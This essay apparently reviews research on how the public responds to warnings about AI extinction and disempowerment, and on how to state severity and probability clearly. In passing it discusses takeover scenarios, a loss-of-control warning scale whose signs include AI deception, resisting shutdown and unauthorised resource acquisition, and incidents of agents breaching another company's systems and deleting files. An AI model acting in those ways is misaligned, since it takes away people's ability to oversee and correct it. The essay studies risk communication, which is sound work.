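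The organisation then asked a new group to explain their answers, and sorted the replies of the 342 people who disagreed with the statement. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems were more important. About 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Some of these people may have been rejecting the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the danger itself. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, so campaigners who avoid the subject for fear of sounding like a film may be too cautious. People don't always know or admit their real reasons, though.

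### What warnings do to people's beliefs

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such dangers, ran some of the first tests of whether warnings change minds. It showed news articles or videos about AI and extinction to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, and questioned them before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the list. However, the study had no comparison group, and participants who were asked the same question before and after a warning could guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

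The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, because they randomly assigned people to different messages. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

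The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as some critics of the 2023 statement had argued. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, the headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the third experiment didn't reproduce this. In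 every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss other dangers. It doesn't fully settle whether such warnings distract from those dangers, because participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so one issue could still crowd out another there. Participants also answered straight after reading, so it's unknown how long the effect lasted.

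In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but the main results are ratings of what AI could do, how likely that was and how large the impact would be. These ratings measure belief, and someone can believe a harm is very likely without worrying about it. The experiments also measured whether people would support or sign a petition, but the article's main results don't include the answers.

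A smaller study suggests that a warning can lower people's opinion of AI without clearly changing what they think about losing control of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' opinions, and found little or no immediate effect among 718 people. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

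The evidence for the first of these changes was overwhelming. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor doesn't measure how large the change was. The result was inconclusive for questions about losing control, such as whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. That may be because the survey asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, which makes a small change hard to detect. This part of the study had no control group either.

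### An evening with Soares

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 people thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. After the event, 29 people gave a higher answer than before, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges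 and the two medians are the midpoints of adjacent ranges (40–60% and 60–80%).

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before gave a higher answer, and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

Respondents also said whether they agreed, in the words of the 2023 statement, that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

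The attendees had chosen to go to an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they can't represent the public. There was no control group, half the audience is missing from the results, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and also that people may have felt social pressure to agree. The study shows that an interested audience, especially the newcomers in it, can become somewhat more pessimistic in an hour, but not what they did afterward.

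A less committed audience may be harder to move. An AI Impacts survey of about 570 people found that arguments that AI is dangerous raised people's estimates of the risk by only about 1.3% on average. When people also saw counterarguments, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Kestin raised counterarguments at Harvard too, but Soares was there to answer them. The survey figures come from an AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, so they deserve less weight than the others.

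### Why extinction came last in a test of messages

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper that advises campaigners to begin with jobs and children, seems at first to contradict the studies in which warnings about extinction worked. In its message test, 1,063 Americans were asked in October 2025 what would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test used 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

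Jobs ranked first overall and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was in the bottom two for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important, but it produces only a ranking. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act, or if none would have. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also greatly affect a theme's rank. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. People were also predicting what would make them act, which they may not be good at.

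The results for extinction look much less contradictory when the outcomes are separated. A dash in the table means the study's main results don't cover that outcome.

| Study | Belief | Worry | Priority | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Estimate up 6.8 points | – | – | – |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Up about 0.25 points out of 5 | – | – | – |
| Hou and colleagues | Loss of control: inconclusive | – | – | – |
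| Kestin and Soares | Average up 6 points | – | Strong agreement up from 73% to 85% | – |
| *From catastrophic to concrete* | – | – | – | Extinction last of six themes |
| The Argument | 27% think extinction likely | – | 6% put AI in their top two issues | – |

Warnings can make people think extinction is more likely, but those same people can still find a message about their job a better reason to write to a politician. None of the studies in the table measures what people did afterwards.

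*From catastrophic to concrete* admits that nobody has directly tested whether its explanation, that people avoid thinking about death, applies to AI. A simpler possible explanation is that people choose the message about the problem they expect to face first.

### What research on health warnings predicts

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, or fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly ones about diseases and dangerous habits. According to an influential theory that Kim Witte published in 1992, people who hear such a message first judge whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they decide that it isn't serious or couldn't affect them, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. People who doubt either one remain afraid, and may reduce their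 fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students either a frightening booklet about tetanus or a milder one. The frightening version changed what students said about vaccination, but made little difference to whether they got vaccinated. Students were more likely to get the injection if they were also given a campus map showing the health centre and a suggestion to plan when to go. About 28% of those students got it, compared with 3% of the others.

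In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals had a modest positive effect (0.29 standard deviations) on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also told people about an action they could take. Frightening messages that suggested no action still tended to help a little, and there was no sign that they generally backfired. These results are a reason to doubt the stronger claim in *From catastrophic to concrete* that many people may be unable to engage with warnings about extinction.

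It is harder to say how far this applies to AI. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk whatever other smokers do, but writing to a senator about superintelligence barely changes the writer's own chance of dying unless many other people write too and governments then do something that works. So the audience has to believe that a whole movement can be effective, and it is hard to convince them of that in a leaflet.

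If the theory carries over, a warning should work better when it comes with a particular bill, the date of the vote and the phone number of someone who can influence it. Saying that disaster is almost certain may also discourage people who would have acted if they had thought it could help. None of the AI studies described here compared the same warning with and without a suggested action, so this is still a guess.

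Research on climate change offers a closer comparison, since one person can't prevent that either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that personalised letters produced stronger emotions but no more willingness to act on climate change. A letter from a future child worked no better than one from an unrelated person. The experiment tested only one set of letters, but it suggests that strong emotion in a focus group is not reliable evidence that a campaign will succeed.

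The theory may also explain a result in *From catastrophic to concrete*. People in its focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. When people can do something about a danger themselves, they may do that instead of demanding a new law. So although jobs did best in the message test, a campaign about jobs could lead more people to retrain than to contact their representative.

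### What newer tests and polls add

The research firm Engagious tested longer arguments with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. People in such tests turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Both versions of the script moved from present problems, such as jobs and data centres, to future catastrophes and then to regulation.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two scripts warning about AI. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, participants instead heard the story of the Hugging Face breach, which the report describes as having a "sizable persuasive effect". Most hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

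Participants in August also brought up *2001*, *The Terminator* and other films. The new script admitted that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and this doesn't seem to have done any harm. This mildly supports skluug's view that the comparison can help, at least when it comes with a real incident.

Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed several parts of the script at once, so the effect of the Hugging Face story alone is uncertain. The firm was also looking for a message that would support regulation. Still, the result makes sense. Campaigners who want a concrete example can now describe something an AI system has done instead of changing the subject to jobs.

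Whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, the July groups also supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who wants only these measures may therefore not need to convince anyone that humanity could die out. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, a much larger request, and the groups didn't test support for it.

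The resignations and warnings of September 2026 prompted more polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, conducted less than a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, including 17% who called this almost certain. About half thought the AI leaders who issued the warnings believed them.

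In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and SmarterArticles concludes that the September warnings increased this belief. They may have, but the two polls don't show it, because someone who considers a disaster unlikely can still call it a moderate risk. The figure in the second poll, which asked about risk, could therefore be higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

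Over three years of warnings, concern about AI seems to have grown a lot among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in late September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This fits the July dial tests, in which the opinions of chief executives did not move conservatives.

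Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of those concerned about human survival may therefore be thinking mainly of terrorists or dictators rather than a loss of control.

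The same poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. These answers are closer to what Amodei asked for than to what MIRI wants.

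There is much less evidence about whether people act. SmarterArticles points to a February 2026 march in London that drew about 300 people and that one organiser called the largest AI safety protest ever. It also notes that AI wasn't among the 16 problems in Gallup's March survey of American worries, but this is weak evidence because respondents couldn't choose a problem that wasn't listed.

The march took place before the September warnings, so it can't show that they failed. People do act on AI, and local campaigns had blocked or delayed dozens of data centres by then or soon after. Those campaigners had a specific building to oppose and a planning authority that could refuse it, which roughly matches the recommendations in research on fear appeals. People who fear extinction have no target as specific, and no authority that can stop it as directly.

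### Extinction compared with disempowerment

None of these studies tests whether the severity of the predicted outcome changes people's response. Hoes and Gilardi compare existential risks with present harms, but these also differ in how soon they might happen and how familiar they are. The six themes in *From catastrophic to concrete* differ in the same ways. The question at Harvard combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, so a person who moved from 50% to 70% might have become more afraid of dying or of living under an AI government. The poll questions are about destroying humanity or threatening its survival, so they don't measure views on a future in which people survive without power.

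Participants in a study by Hoes and Gilardi rated how significant various outcomes of AI would be if they happened, and gave existential risks about the same score as present harms and benefits. This may mean that severity matters less to audiences than campaigners assume, but people probably don't consider biased software as bad as the end of the world. Perhaps they took "significant" to mean "important", or gave high scores to everything and had no room left at the top of the scale. A survey that can't detect a difference between human extinction and a biased hiring program is unlikely to detect one between extinction and disempowerment.

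A better experiment would describe the same AI, the same cause and the same probability to all participants, and vary only the ending. In one version, everyone dies. In another, half of humanity dies and the survivors never regain control. In a third, nobody dies, but people permanently lose all say over their future, and in a fourth they recover control after a terrible year. Researchers could ask about belief, worry and priority separately, and offer participants a real petition at the end.

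This wouldn't need an unusually large sample. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, roughly 200 people per version would usually be enough to detect the 0.28-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found. The difference between two endings is probably smaller than the difference between a warning and no warning. If it were half as large, each version would need about 800 people, or 3,200 in all, which is fewer than took part in the largest of their three experiments. Until somebody does this, a speaker who says "everyone will die" because it sounds more persuasive than "we will lose all power" is guessing.

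## Expressing severity and uncertainty in one message

Someone who puts their p(doom) at 10% might mean the chance that everyone dies, or the chance that people permanently lose power, whether or not they survive.

Paul Christiano's guesses from 2023 show how much a person's p(doom) can depend on which outcome counts as doom. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people die because of one within ten years of building powerful AI at 11%. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years, through a takeover or in some other way, at 46%.

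### What a single number leaves out

*Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (Nesov, 2025) argues that someone can have a p(doom) of 20% and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90–98%. They may count only the most extreme outcomes as doom, and they may expect AIs to leave humanity the Solar System but keep the billions of galaxies that people could otherwise have reached. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

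The title refers to a "motte and bailey", a debating trick in which a speaker benefits from a bold claim but defends only a safer one. The safe claim here is that doom is unlikely, and the bold one is that humanity will probably keep most of its potential. The trick also works in the other direction. Someone who states a very high p(doom) may be counting moderate losses of power as doom, and may put the probability of extinction at only 50%.

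One reader of the post had taken "doom" to include any global catastrophe, which some people define as the death of a tenth of humanity. Nesov recommends saying what you expect about permanent disempowerment specifically. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, would drop the term and specify which future events a probability covers. He notes that people also differ on the time span, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

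Defenders of the term say it quickly separates people who put the danger at 0.1% from people who put it at 50%, a difference that often explains their disagreements about policy. That makes it a reasonable way to start a conversation, but a public warning has to make sense on its own.

Surveys can hide severity in the same way. The 2023 survey described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, like the 2022 one, combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers from its 2,778 AI researchers can't show how many of them expected survivors.

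### A 10% chance of takeover

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each think there is a 10% chance that AI takes over this century, and neither thinks people would ever regain control. Ana believes, like Greenblatt, that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, while Ben thinks 95% would. For simplicity, assume that AI could cause extinction only through a takeover.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
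|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 10% × 0.25 = 2.5% | 10% × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| Some people survive without power | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Permanent loss of power, with or without survivors | 10% | 10% |

If a journalist asks for their p(doom) and both take it to mean extinction, Ana seems almost four times less worried than Ben, although they agree on how likely humanity is to lose power. If both include disempowerment, both say 10%, and nobody learns that they disagree about how likely anyone would be to survive. If only Ana includes it, she says 10% and Ben says 9.5%, and they seem to agree only because they are using different definitions.

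People can go wrong just as easily when working backwards from a number. If someone with Ana's view of takeovers said that extinction was 10% likely, they would have to think a takeover was 40% likely, because 10% ÷ 0.25 = 40%. A listener therefore needs to know both the chance of a takeover and the chance that a takeover would kill everyone.

If people might regain control after a takeover, the message would need a separate probability for permanent loss of power. If they regained control after one takeover in five, Ana's estimate of that probability would fall from 10% to 8%, while her estimate for extinction would stay at 2.5%.

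Splitting a risk into parts can also make it seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) reports six experiments in which people read about several routes to an outcome, each with its own probability. People tend to think the outcome less likely after reading such a list, partly because a few misunderstand it and give very low answers. A warning that listed a 4% chance of takeover through cyberattacks, 3% through war and 3% through bribery might therefore worry people less than one that gave a single figure of 10%. Ana would do better to give the 10% first and then say how much of it is extinction.

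### How people read "likely"

Many speakers call a disaster "likely" or "very unlikely" instead of giving a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, gives such words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the panel's probability words as intended. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences, most of them taken unchanged from the panel's 2007 report, and asked what probability each was meant to convey. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When "very unlikely" appeared without numbers beside it, the median answer was 33%, more than three times the highest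 value the panel intended. Double negatives may explain some of this, since one sentence called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

These errors would matter for AI warnings at both ends of the probability scale. If a speaker calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 5%, some listeners could think the chance is one in three. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "overwhelmingly more likely" could sound weaker than they intend.

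Adding numbers to probability words helps readers interpret them as intended. When Budescu and colleagues printed the panel's range beside each word, the share of best guesses outside that range fell from 53% to 41%. A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that readers in every sample placed the words closer to 50% than intended. Numbers again reduced the error and made readings more similar across languages.

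The number has to be in the same sentence as the probability word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports, which use a similar list of words. When the official range followed the word in brackets, the ranges people gave overlapped with it by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when they pointed at the word, helped much less. In an earlier climate survey, participants opened the table only about one time in eight. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed this research for its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) and found consistent criticism of using the words alone.

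Numbers don't help if the event is vaguely defined, though. The panel had called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely, and Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. They advise defining the event as precisely as possible before giving it a probability. "A 10% chance of doom" doesn't follow this advice, because it gives a fairly precise number without defining the event.

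An outcome's severity can also affect how likely it sounds. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia turned forecasts into warnings. Given the same numerical probability, they tended to choose a higher likelihood category for severe damage than for minor damage. In the main study, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines.

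Readers also let severity affect how they interpret probabilities. In an earlier experiment that Liefgreen and colleagues describe, people thought an "unlikely" rise in sea level was more probable if it would drown an island than if high cliffs protected the island. One explanation is that underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. "A small chance" of extinction may therefore sound larger than "a small chance" of a power cut, and a frightened speaker may choose stronger words than their own estimate supports. Stating a number makes these effects easier to notice, but people also read percentages as higher when the outcome is worse.

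### Five warning levels

Officials also need a way to describe incidents that have already happened. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale with five warning levels above a baseline. They borrowed the approach from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of an attack. Their seven warning signs include deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

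| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in systems that people use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
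| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale is meant to help policymakers in particular decide when to intervene, without having to understand how a model works. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes Level 3, where people can still reverse what is happening, from Level 4, where they may start to lose that ability.

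The scale distinguishes a worrying laboratory result from repeated failures in products that people use. It also lets governments and companies agree in advance what they would do at each level. Measurable harm begins only at Level 4, so a government that follows the scale can act before anyone is hurt.

But the scale mostly measures how far the warning signs have spread, so it is a poor guide to how much humanity could lose. Level 5 could describe either a ruined economy that recovers in ten years or the death of every human. Gradual disempowerment might never register on the scale, because the signs are all ways AI systems go wrong, and humans could gradually lose power even if the systems don't go wrong.

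Incidents can also be hard to assign to a level. The Hugging Face breach began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached another company's real systems, which suggests at least Level 2. If it caused measurable harm, someone could argue for Level 4, although people stopped the agents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they warn that by Level 4 the systems involved may already be widely used.

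The public may misjudge the distance between levels too. The European avalanche scale also has five levels, and forecasters intend the danger to rise more with each step. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked Scottish hikers, climbers and skiers who use the scale how likely a person would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. Their answers averaged about 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%, rising in almost even steps. Professional forecasters also underestimated how sharply the risk rises. If people read the AI scale in the same way, moving from Level 4 to Level 5 might seem no worse than moving from Level 1 to Level 2.

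The scale's name creates a further problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state where the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Most incidents at Levels 1 to 3 don't meet that definition. A newspaper could still report that "AI loss of control" had reached Level 2 because a few coding agents had deleted files they were supposed to keep. If people hear this every few months and nothing much happens, they may ignore the phrase when it describes something nobody can undo.

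This worry about crying wolf is reasonable, and Apollo Research addresses it by not counting its mildest degree as loss of control. But keeping quiet about small failures would be worse, because they are some of the best evidence of what larger ones might look like. Officials could publish every incident, call those at Levels 1 to 3 "warning signs", and reserve "loss of control" for cases where people have lost control.

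### Three sample warnings

A warning about the future should state the outcome, how permanent it would be, how likely it is, and what that likelihood depends on. It should also mention that other experts disagree. The three samples below are attempts to do this in a few sentences.

The first is for readers who accept the extinction view:

> If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, we think it is very likely (more than 90%) that every human will die. Other researchers expect some people to survive, and some doubt that an AI could kill everyone.

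The second is for readers who think many people might survive a takeover:

> If AI development continues as it is, we think there is roughly a 10% chance that AI systems will permanently take all power from humans this century. That includes a 2.5% chance that everyone dies. In the other takeover scenarios, many people might live, but they would never govern themselves again. Some researchers think almost nobody would survive a takeover, and others think people could regain control.

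The third is for readers who expect a gradual loss:

> If companies and governments keep replacing people with AI wherever it is cheaper, we think it is likely (60–80%) that by 2060 most people will have no way to change how they are governed, whether by voting, striking or protesting. No AI would have to attack anyone. People could reverse this at first, but they might not notice when it became permanent. Other researchers expect voters to keep control.

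The figure in the first warning follows MIRI's view, the second uses Ana's numbers, and the 60–80% in the third is invented.

| | Extinction view | Survival view | Gradual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every human dies | AI takes all power; many people might live | Most people lose political influence |
| Permanence | Follows from extinction | Permanent | Reversible at first, then perhaps permanent |
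| Probability | More than 90% | 10%, including 2.5% for extinction | 60–80% |
| Condition | Somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's | AI development continues as it is | AI keeps replacing people wherever it is cheaper |
| Disagreement | Whether anyone would survive, and whether AI could do it | How many would survive, and whether people could recover | Whether voters would keep control |

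The first warning is the easiest to understand, but its meaning depends on the word "if". A journalist who left out the condition would turn it into a forecast that humanity has less than a 10% chance of surviving, even if the speaker thinks governments will probably stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

The second is harder to follow because it contains two probabilities, one of which includes the other, so it gives the total first. The first sentence includes "permanently" because journalists may quote only that sentence, and without the word a takeover could sound like a coup that people later reverse.

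The third is the hardest to check. It mentions voting, striking and protesting because "disempowerment" alone would be almost as vague as "doom". People in 2060 could still argue about whether an election had changed anything, so the 60–80% means less than a probability of extinction would. A speaker who can't say what would count as having no influence should probably leave the number out.

All three mention disagreement at the end, where an editor is most likely to cut it. Starting with "Some researchers, including us, think" would make it harder to remove.
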